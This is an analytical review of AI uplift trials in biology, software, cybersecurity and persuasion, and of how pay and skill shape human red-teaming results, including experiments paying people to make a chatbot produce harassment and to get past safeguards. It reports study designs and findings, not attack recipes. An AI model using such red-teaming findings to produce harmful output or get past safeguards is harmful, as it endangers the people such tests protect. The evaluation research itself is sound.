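Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices with similar AI systems and found a much larger effect than Active Site did. Across eight sets of biology problems, participants got about 5% right without AI and more than 17% with it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices as 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of the accuracy rates, which is the measure Active Site used, is about 3.4. This is still more than twice Active Site's pooled estimate and above the top of its credible interval.

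The trial was effectively two studies. In the first, ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked on written problems over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. In the second, 47 people who could program and had scientific or technical backgrounds each did a coding task, usually only one, in a single arm. Alternating removes differences in ability between arms, but it also means the results for six of the eight problem sets depend on ten people, who may not be typical of novices.

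Novices with AI scored higher than experts with only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, with or without AI. The extra time might explain the novices' lead of only 5.5 points over the experts, but it cannot explain their improvement with AI.

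AI helped on all but one of the trial's eight problem sets. The exception was the longest, a virology design task with a 13-hour limit. The average score on it was 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think AI didn't help because they gave everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, so participants had less to search for. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake. The large gains came from problems with limits of 90 minutes to six hours.

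Most of the people who did the written problems were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good results. The researchers say this protected against cheating, but it may also have reduced participants' effort. The rules also allowed participants to stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint.

Low effort could have raised the uplift estimate here, because copying an AI system's answer often worked. On questions about handling human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while AI systems working alone averaged 41.1%. Suppose participants gave up on a fifth of the questions in each condition, failing them without AI and copying the AI's answer with it. By the copying formula in the previous section, the true uplift would be about 28 percentage points, so low effort would account for only about 3 of the 31 points measured.

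### A pilot with ten people

Romero-Severson and colleagues tested practical work on a much smaller scale than Active Site did. They asked ten Los Alamos employees to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 and one of the five without it completed the procedure on the first attempt.

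If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, only a result as lopsided as four successes to none or five to one would meet the usual 5% threshold. A second attempt raised the AI group's total to four. The researchers report one further success in the control group, which would bring its total to two, but they give the total as three. Specialists had also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt.

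Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should not design uplift studies around significance tests. They argue that participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of what people did at each stage, including how they used the AI system and where they failed. For example, before the main pilot they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept giving instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none, which a success rate would not have revealed.

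OpenAI had raised a related objection in 2024, that significance tests are mainly meant to prevent false alarms, but missing a real effect may be worse in a study of dangerous capabilities. Smaller trials are more likely to miss real effects, so a developer that treats every non-significant result as reassuring will get more false reassurance from them.

These are good reasons to record more than success or failure and to report a range of plausible effects, but weaker reasons to give up on larger samples. Random assignment evens out differences in motivation between groups if there are enough participants. Ten participants can show how AI helps or misleads a novice, but not how much it changes a novice's chance of success.

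The Los Alamos team also recommends choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for measuring any uplift. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but hardly anyone could complete it with AI either. The team's recommendation to divide the procedure into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the one before, deals with this problem better. In the Active Site trial, participants generally had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt one of the later tasks, so the results for that task came mostly from people who had already succeeded at growing cells.

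### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic reports its uplift trials in the system cards it publishes with new models. The earlier trials tested novices. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4 did notably better at a planning task about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The same paper criticises earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten participants. A small trial can therefore greatly affect a release, although Anthropic also considered other evidence.

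Later trials included people with doctorates. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that experts with AI did 1.97 times as well on a virology task as experts with only the internet. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), it reported a trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Out of a perfect score of 1, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

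The later ratio, about 1.7, is lower than the earlier one, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model. The tasks were different, and because the control group scored 0.37, the later ratio could not have exceeded 2.7 even if everyone with AI had answered perfectly. The lower ratio therefore does not show that AI had become less useful to experts.

The participants in these later trials were closer to the expert attackers described in developers' thresholds. But the trials tested planning, so they share the main limitation of OpenAI's 2024 trial. An expert may write a better plan with AI and still fail to carry it out, or may already have the practical skill and need only the plan.

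### What pay, training and time can explain

The most useful comparison is between Active Site's trial and the one by Scale AI and SecureBio. Both gave biology novices access to some of the same mid-2025 models and paid them by the hour, with no apparent reward for success. Success rates without AI were similar, at 6.6% for Active Site's core sequence and about 5% for Scale AI and SecureBio's computer-based problems. But the estimated effects of AI differed widely, and differences in the form of pay, the strength of the models or the participants' knowledge of biology are unlikely to explain most of that gap.

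The type of work is a better explanation, since a correct answer is enough to complete a written problem, while a laboratory procedure must still be carried out. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AI did not help with the 13-hour task, which participants did at a computer. How much searching a task requires may also matter. AI seems to help novices most when they do not know where to begin, and less when the researchers have already given them the main source.

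The two trials also differed in their participants' skill with AI. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour introduction, while Scale AI and SecureBio's participants included expert red-teamers and others who had experience testing models or writing prompts. That experience may account for part of the larger uplift. Active Site's participants all took the introduction before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the trial shows what AI adds for people with four hours of training but not the effect of the training itself.

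OpenAI trained its participants too, and found no link between their previous use of AI and the accuracy of their answers. Active Site found no clear evidence that AI helped experienced users more than others (p = 0.12). But neither trial was large enough to rule out a substantial benefit from experience with AI. Frequent AI users may also differ from others in many ways.

Comparing novices who used AI with AI systems working alone gives better evidence that users' skill matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI systems alone scored 49.2% on one set of molecular biology questions, while novices who could consult them scored 25.3%. On a very difficult general test, however, novices with AI did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best AI system alone. The same comparison can't be made for the laboratory trials because the AI systems could not do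 the practical work by themselves.

Results within the trials suggest that the effect of time on uplift depends on whether people can eventually manage without AI. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, but more than half of the control arm eventually succeeded too, so a shorter trial might have found greater uplift on that task. On most of Scale AI and SecureBio's computer-based problems, scores without AI hardly changed as the hours passed, while scores with AI improved, so a shorter limit would have reduced the uplift. Comparing the two trials by length is less helpful. Active Site's participants had up to 156 hours and gained little, while Scale AI and SecureBio's had a few hours for each problem and gained a lot, but this difference is not good evidence that extra time makes AI less useful.

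Critics who think trials with volunteers understate the danger are right to ask for longer trials when the task is too hard for a novice without AI. On easier tasks, a long trial may make AI look less useful than it would be to an attacker with little time.

Pay is the hardest factor to assess. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, coders earned almost twice as much as the people who did written problems, but they also had different backgrounds and tasks, so comparing the two groups can't show whether higher pay affected the results. In the Active Site trial, there is little sign that people stopped trying. Attendance was high, those in the AI arm kept asking questions, and participants in both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

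A bonus for success could not have increased the gain from AI much by improving attendance. Regular attenders gained 17 points from AI in the cell-growing task, compared with 13.5 points for the whole group, so perfect attendance would probably have added only about four points to that gain. A bonus might still have changed what people did during the sessions. If better pay had a large effect in a trial like this, it would have to come from harder thinking, more careful work or better use of the AI system.

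### Whether experts or novices gain more

Of these research teams, only OpenAI reported separate uplift figures for experts and less trained people on the same questions. Its experts gained about three and a half times as much accuracy as its students. This fits the argument that trained people ask better questions and make better use of the answers. OpenAI also read ten responses from each group and found that the experts had asked for more detail.

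But OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. Roughly 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent considerable time trying to get past the safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

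The experts' advantage is also hard to detect in a small trial, because it is a difference between two differences and is therefore less certain than either. A trial with 25 people in each of four groups has an 80% chance of detecting the advantage only if experts gain at least 1.1 standard deviations more than non-experts. To detect an advantage of half a standard deviation, a trial would need about 126 people in each group, or roughly 500 in all, half of them experts.

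The other trials seem to offer a way round this, since some tested novices and others tested experts. But the answer depends on which measure of uplift is used:

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices at a computer (Scale AI and SecureBio) | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 |
| Experts planning on paper (Anthropic, 2026) | 37% | 64% | 27 points | 1.7 |
| Novices growing cells (Active Site) | 55% | 69% | 14 points | 1.2 |

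Experts gained the most in percentage points, while novices working at a computer gained the most as a ratio. The two novice groups' ratios differed more from each other than from the experts' ratio. Differences in the type of task could easily produce gaps this large, even if expertise had no effect. The experts' trial was also more recent and may have used stronger models. Its scores measured the quality of plans, while the other rows count correct answers or successful participants.

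In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI helped participants with more biology experience more than it helped the others (p = 0.27). But nearly all the participants were novices, so comparing those with very little experience to those with slightly more does not settle whether experience affects how much AI helps.

Even less evidence exists about people between these extremes, who may most closely resemble Aum Shinrikyo's scientists. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of something outside their speciality. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, partly because the AI's false statements misled them, but the difference was not statistically significant. General training in biology may not be enough to recognise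 a mistake in an unfamiliar part of the subject.

The largest gap is that no published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts. Experts might gain more than novices because they have the hands-on skill to follow good advice, or less because they already know most of the information an AI system can provide. Developers whose thresholds refer to expert teams currently have to judge how much AI would help those teams in the laboratory from written plans.

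## Who accepts the pay: software, cyber and persuasion studies

Pay can change the result of a study even if it doesn't change how hard anyone works, because it affects who joins, who stays and which tasks they are willing to do. Economists call this selection. The biology trials provide little evidence about it, since their organisers chose the tasks and almost equal numbers left each arm of the Active Site trial. Software development provides better evidence, because researchers ran much the same trial twice at very different rates of pay.

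When people refuse to join a trial, they change who its result applies to. It is worse when people drop out after learning that they must work without AI, because this also distorts the comparison between the groups with and without AI.

### Slower with AI at $150 an hour

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the first trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had already worked on for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Every developer therefore had to accept doing about half their tasks without AI.

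Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%, although the researchers had offered them up to $50 each for accuracy.

Hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry, and they reported their own hours. But they wanted the work done, and other developers usually reviewed it before it went into the project. If hourly pay slowed them by the same proportion with and without AI, the 19% figure would not change.

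### The same trial at $50 an hour

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools and paying developers $50 an hour. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate is a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero change.

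METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One of the original developers wanted to help the research but was torn because "I really like using AI!" In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

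A simple calculation shows how the rate of pay could affect such a choice. Suppose the developer would otherwise do the task with AI, unpaid. Let *w* be the hourly pay, *v* the value the developer puts on an hour of free time, and *r* the time the task takes with AI as a share of the time it takes without. A developer who offers the task to the study has an even chance of having to do it without AI. Offering it is worthwhile if

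*w* × (1 + *r*) > *v* × (1 − *r*)

For the task that takes either two hours or 20, *r* is 0.1. The developer can expect 11 paid hours on average, including nine that AI would have saved. Those nine hours are worth $900 to a developer who values an hour at $100. At $50 an hour, the study pays $550 on average, so the developer keeps the task out of the study. At $150 an hour, it pays $1,650, so the developer includes the task. By the same formula, this developer would hold back every task on which AI saves more than two-thirds of the time if paid $50 an hour, and no tasks if paid $150.

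Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. If AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others, the average saving is 26%, but a trial without those two tasks will measure 10%.

METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI caused more of the selection than the pay cut did, though the cut probably contributed. Pay and tools changed together, so the trials can't separate their effects. The problems METR describes would affect the estimate in different ways:

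| What happened in the second trial | Likely error in the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected most from AI refused to join | Too low, if their expectations were right |
| Developers held back tasks that they thought AI would speed up greatly | Too low, if they judged the tasks correctly |
| Some developers did not finish tasks they had to do without AI | Too low, if they abandoned the slowest ones |
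| Developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and struggled to report their time | Too low if they counted the waiting, too high if they left out time spent on the AI agent's work |
| Lower pay put off people whose time was expensive | Unclear, since they might gain more or less than average |

The first two rows depend on developers knowing how much AI helps them, and the 2025 trial is good evidence that they often don't. If enthusiasm for AI were unrelated to the actual benefit, losing the enthusiasts would shrink the sample without biasing the average. METR's conclusion that its estimate is a lower bound is therefore plausible but not certain. A developer who expects AI to make a particular task ten times as fast could also be exaggerating, but is less likely to be wrong about whether it helps.

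An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much selection might lower the measured speed-up. METR's data imply a speed-up of about 6% across all the developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour a larger effect, the reanalysis finds a speed-up of about 20%, which its author does not offer as a best guess.

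The organiser of a biological uplift trial sets the tasks, so participants can't hold any back, but they can turn down a place or leave when they learn they are in the control arm. People who depend on AI may want more money to spend eight weeks without it. Paying only the control arm more would help keep them, but the arms would then differ in pay as well as in access to AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but expects this would deter more people.

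### Paying people to set the clock

METR also pays people to establish how long tasks take, in order to calculate an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task that the system completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains how it works. Contractors with professional experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR averages the successful times to get the task's length, *t*, and fits a curve to the AI system's results:

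probability of success = *σ*[*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)]

Here *h* is the time horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that equals one half when its input is zero, which happens when *t* equals *h*. If the contractors had taken twice as long over every task, the same AI results would have given a horizon twice as long. Slow or poorly motivated people therefore make an AI system look more capable.

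METR had the contractors attempt a few small tasks from one of its own software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 81. Motivation probably explains little of this gap, because the contractors often did not know the project's tools. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's, so the paper suggests that a time horizon reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer. If the same gap held for every task, a ten-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be about half an hour to two hours based on the staff's.

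Contractors who gave up had the opposite effect. Because the bonuses depended on success, someone stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by guessing, or by quitting and starting another. METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The others included failures, attempts at tasks outside the set and attempts that broke the rules, for example by using AI. On longer tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

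Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one contractor finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight, and a third quits but would have needed 16. METR uses the geometric mean, which is four hours for the two successes but would be 6.3 hours with the third person's time included. An AI system that completes this task therefore looks less capable than it is. So the estimate of AI ability is too high if unmotivated contractors work slowly and too low if they quit.

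Quitting also affects direct comparisons between people's success rates and an AI system's. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours a task, but their time horizon, measured by the method METR uses for AI systems, was only about 1.5 hours. The paper calls this artificially low and attributes it to the pay scheme. A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how sensitive such a comparison can be to the human success rate. Its author estimated the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5's success rate would fall to the contractors' and got the absurd figure in the title. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the answer would be 35.9 minutes. The author warned readers not to over-interpret the large figure and used it to argue for better human baselines.

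METR's standard estimate for the same model was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) notes that top engineers would be faster than its contractors and that different ways of handling human times could change a horizon by more than a quarter. The trend over time is more reliable than any single estimate, since an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the rate of growth unchanged. But for most of the longer tasks, the human times are estimates and no person has attempted the task, so errors there could distort the recent trend. METR revised its human time estimates for 26 tasks when it enlarged its task set that month, according to its description of the new set (METR, 2026).

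Changing the instructions can remove the reason to quit. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR used the same contractors and similar bonuses but told them to get the best score they could in eight hours. METR reports that the contractors scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. Whether the experts outscored AI agents depended on the time limit. With two hours for each task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

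### Novices, experts and hacking contests

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run an uplift trial on cyberattacks by people below expert level. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants, some novices and some more technical, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading AI models of 2025. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences between the two arms were not statistically significant.

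The trial is weak evidence that novices gain more from AI than experts. If it had equal numbers of novices and technical participants, each group would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The 13-point gap between the two groups' uplift estimates could then have a standard error of up to 16 points. Refusals may also have reduced the uplift, since the model refused to answer half of the participants with AI at least once.

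Novices gained most from AI on the early questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. A bonus for success might have narrowed the gap by keeping discouraged novices in the control arm going, but it would not have given them the skills.

Selection also complicates the trial's results on speed, which cover only participants who completed a challenge. Novices finished 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, their times would have lowered the AI arm's average speed, and the true speedup for a given novice would be larger than 2.2 times.

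Newer AI systems have already made the main result out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. Using models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, with simple prompts that needed no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and the whole set cost less than $20. The human participants had up to eight hours. Once an AI system can do the whole task, the user's training matters much less, and a trial with last year's chatbots is weak evidence about the current risk.

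Hacking contests attract more skilled people than most trials can afford, but the competitors choose how to compete. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box. Among teams that attempted a challenge, about 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%.

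The smaller gap among the best teams could mean that AI helps experts less. It could also mean that teams willing to set up an AI agent for a contest were already keener or more skilled, while the human-only group included many casual entrants. Looking only at the best teams would remove most of the casual entrants and so reduce the gap, even if AI helped everyone equally. The contest organisers did not assign teams at random, so the figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

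A small payment can also leave a study with only those who would have taken part anyway. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recruited volunteers from the entrants to a 24-hour contest and paid them $10 for completing the study. That is about 40 cents for each hour of the contest, so the money can hardly have been their reason for competing. These volunteers may be more like hackers who work out of interest than hired participants are, but they probably also like trying new AI tools more than the average entrant does.

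### Paying for better human rivals

Persuasion studies often compare AI directly with people, rather than people with and without AI, so a weak human group makes the AI look more dangerous. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid the human persuaders for performance and still found that AI was more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave one group of human persuaders that same pay and then recruited stronger ones. Persuaders held typed conversations with members of the public, who rated their agreement with a British policy before and after. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and how many more points AI moved it.

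| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Rewards for results | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament | £24 | Prizes up to £1,000; about £8 a conversation | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Prizes up to £1,000 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
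| 56 elite debaters | £30 | Prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 a conversation | 8 hours' research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | Prizes up to £1,000; about £10 a conversation | 16 hours' research, 7 hours' practice in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first two groups both had performance pay. A £10 bonus for one worker in ten averages £1 per worker, which may be too little to satisfy Smith's dominance condition, while the tournament winners earned about £86 each from their conversations alone. Replacing ordinary workers with the winners reduced AI's lead by about a third, which fits Rehse and colleagues' emphasis on recruitment. But the winners were also paid more and had more practice, so skill may not explain all of the reduction.

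The canvassers earned almost six times as much an hour as the tournament winners but moved opinion only about as far. They had no bonus for each conversation, and many may have been more used to talking than typing. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place, but it added only one point on average, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. None of the 275 persuaders in the opinion experiments with workers, tournament winners and debaters scored above the AI average.

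Between 3.5% and 5.0% of the people being persuaded dropped out of each experiment after being matched with a partner, and in two experiments they left human persuaders more often than AI. To check whether this explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds, a method that would also suit uplift trials. Suppose an uplift trial starts with 100 people in each arm. In the AI arm 90 stay and 36 succeed (40%), while in the control arm 75 stay and 15 succeed (20%). The organiser removes 15 people from the AI arm so that 75 remain in each. The AI arm's success rate would be 28% if all 15 had succeeded and 48% if all 15 had failed. Uplift is therefore between 8 and 28 percentage points, provided that being in the AI arm never made anyone more likely to leave. In the persuasion experiments, AI's lead stayed above zero even in the worst case.

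The result also held when people could donate real money. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm and AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence a person and AI by about 21 pence.

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from speed, which pay can hardly change. The debaters averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A professional propagandist could prepare long answers and paste them in, so results from even these well-paid experts may understate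 what a skilled human could do without AI.

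## How payment schemes and skill affect what red-teamers find

Participants in an uplift trial usually all work on a task the organiser has set, but red-teamers choose where to look for weaknesses. A bonus can therefore influence what kinds of failure red-teamers report as well as how hard they work. An organiser who pays a fixed sum per failure may pay repeatedly for one easy discovery and learn little about the rest of the system.

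Rehse, Valet and Walter tested a possible remedy in two experiments, which they describe in a chapter of the thesis *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*. They paid some people for getting a chatbot to write harassing text, and others for getting it to write harassing text unlike what their group had already found. They recruited 521 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, in April 2025, and another 554 in July.

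### Two ways to pay for a harmful output

Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with weak safeguards. The median participant took a little over half an hour. An automatic tool from OpenAI scored each of the model's replies for harassment, from 0 to 1. Each reply also got a novelty score, based on how much its meaning differed from the most similar earlier reply in the same experimental group, excluding replies from the current chat. Participants earned a bonus for the best reply in each chat.

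The economists randomly assigned people to two groups. In the harm-only group, the bonus was a fixed sum multiplied by the harassment score. In the novelty group, it was the same sum multiplied by harassment and then by novelty. Novelty ran from 0 to 1 in April and from 1 to 2 in July. Suppose the fixed sum was £1 and somebody's best reply scored 0.6 for harassment and 0.4 for novelty, which would be 1.4 on the July scale:

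| Group | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only, April and July | £1 × 0.6 | £0.60 |
| Novelty, April | £1 × 0.6 × 0.4 | £0.24 |
| Novelty, July | £1 × 0.6 × 1.4 | £0.84 |

In April, the novelty group could never earn more than the harm-only group for the same reply. If it did worse, participants might have tried less hard because they were paid less, or they might have struggled with the second goal. In July, the novelty group's bonus was the harm-only bonus plus the April novelty bonus (£0.60 + £0.24), so participants could never earn less than the harm-only group for the same reply, even if they ignored novelty. Lower pay therefore could not explain a worse result in July.

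According to an unfinished draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025), participants did not know that another group had different terms. Resentment at unequal pay is therefore unlikely to have affected the results.

### The novelty bonus backfired

The novelty bonus lowered the combined score, which is harassment multiplied by novelty, in both experiments, although the economists had predicted that it would raise the score. The table uses the 0 to 1 novelty scale throughout.

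| Average | April, harm only | April, novelty | July, harm only | July, novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Messages per chat | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Words per chat | 130 | 111 | 136 | 150 |

The combined score was about a fifth lower with the novelty bonus. Two-sided tests give p-values of 0.050 for April and 0.074 for July, so neither result is conclusive alone. The fall in harassment is better established, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.016. The text that participants in the novelty group got from the model was hardly any more varied.

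In April the novelty group also sent fewer messages than the harm-only group (p = 0.023), perhaps because their bonuses were lower. In July the two groups sent almost the same number, but the novelty group still did worse. This supports the economists' explanation that pursuing two goals at once overloaded people. Even when both groups used the same general approach, the novelty group tended to get lower harassment scores, so a worse choice of approach does not explain the difference.

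The bonus may have worked better for people who could already get harmful output. Among replies that scored at least 0.5 for harassment, those from the novelty group were slightly more novel in both experiments, by about 0.02. Rehse and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding novelty only above a minimum level of harm, but they did not test this rule. The comparison also leaves out replies that scored below 0.5, so the remaining replies may come from different sorts of people in the two groups.

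### More money bought more words

The two experiments also roughly test whether higher pay improves red-teaming. The novelty group's pay for a typical reply more than tripled from April to July, while the harm-only group's terms did not change. Words per chat rose by about 35% in the novelty group and 5% in the harm-only group. Average harassment rose by 0.027 in the novelty group and about 0.018 in the harm-only group, so higher pay can account for less than 0.01 of the novelty group's increase.

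The extra money seems to have increased effort far more than results, as Camerer and Hogarth would have predicted. But the evidence is weak. The economists did not randomly assign people to April or July, and the July terms also made novelty less important, because they paid something even for an unoriginal reply. The difference in harassment has a margin of error of about 0.06, so a useful effect of pay is still possible.

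### Skill or luck?

The economists argue for putting recruitment before incentives because the half of participants who had earned the larger bonuses produced nearly all the valuable output under both payment schemes.

This split exaggerates the importance of skill because it ranks people by nearly the same result that it then compares. If everyone were equally skilled and had a 20% chance of success in each of three chats, about 51% of people would fail all three (0.8³), so luck alone would put every success in the upper half. Many real participants scored close to zero, so luck could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would rank people by their first chat and compare their results in the other two.

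The approaches people chose are better evidence that knowledge matters. In April, the three most common approaches had average harassment scores of roughly 0.19 to 0.35, while the two most effective, less popular approaches scored between 0.44 and 0.58. Participants could see the score of every reply, yet many stayed with approaches that worked poorly. The comparison is not randomised, though. More able people may have chosen the better approaches, and some approaches may be easier to use once a chat is already going well.

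Based on these results, the economists recommend training as well as careful recruitment. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, cite a study in which ready-made prompt templates helped non-expert red-teamers perform better. If a template or a short course can make up for inexperience, an organiser may not need to pay for scarce specialists. The coached debaters in the persuasion experiments improved by only about one point, but they were already among the best in their field and had less to learn.

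The Mistral model probably made skill look less important than it would be against a current system. The economists chose it because its safeguards were weak enough for testers to succeed often, which let them compare the groups. Against strong safeguards, most online workers might score zero whatever they were paid, while a few specialists still succeeded. Pay could also matter more in an exercise lasting weeks, when testers would have time to learn. The experiments covered only harassment, so they provide little evidence about searches for dangerous scientific advice, which testers would have to be able to recognise.

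### Testers look for what the scorer counts

When a bonus depends on a score, testers have a reason to raise the score even where it differs from the harm the organiser cares about. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how large that difference can be. They gave eight automatic scorers the same 1,040 replies, which two models had produced under an automated attack. One of the researchers also labelled each reply by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool, the kind of scorer that Rehse and colleagues used, missed 35 of these and wrongly flagged 45 other replies.

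The tool put the overall success rate at 5.6%, close to the 4.6% from the human labels, but only 13 of the 58 replies it flagged were among the 48 that the human counted as successes. If an organiser had paid testers for each flagged reply, 45 payments would have been for replies that the human did not consider successful, and testers would have earned nothing for 35 successful attacks.

Misinformation accounted for 23 of the 35 misses because the tool had no category for it. The tool also classified each reply without the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A tester paid based on the tool's output could earn more by getting the model to refuse in alarming language than by getting it to write convincing fake news. The tool may do better on harassment, for which it has a category. One person provided the human labels, and someone else might have judged some replies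 differently.

The choice of scorer can also change which model looks safer. By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable, with success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's tool gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, while another widely used scorer gave 4.4% and 1.9%. The organiser also has to decide how high a score must be to count as a success. One scorer rated replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

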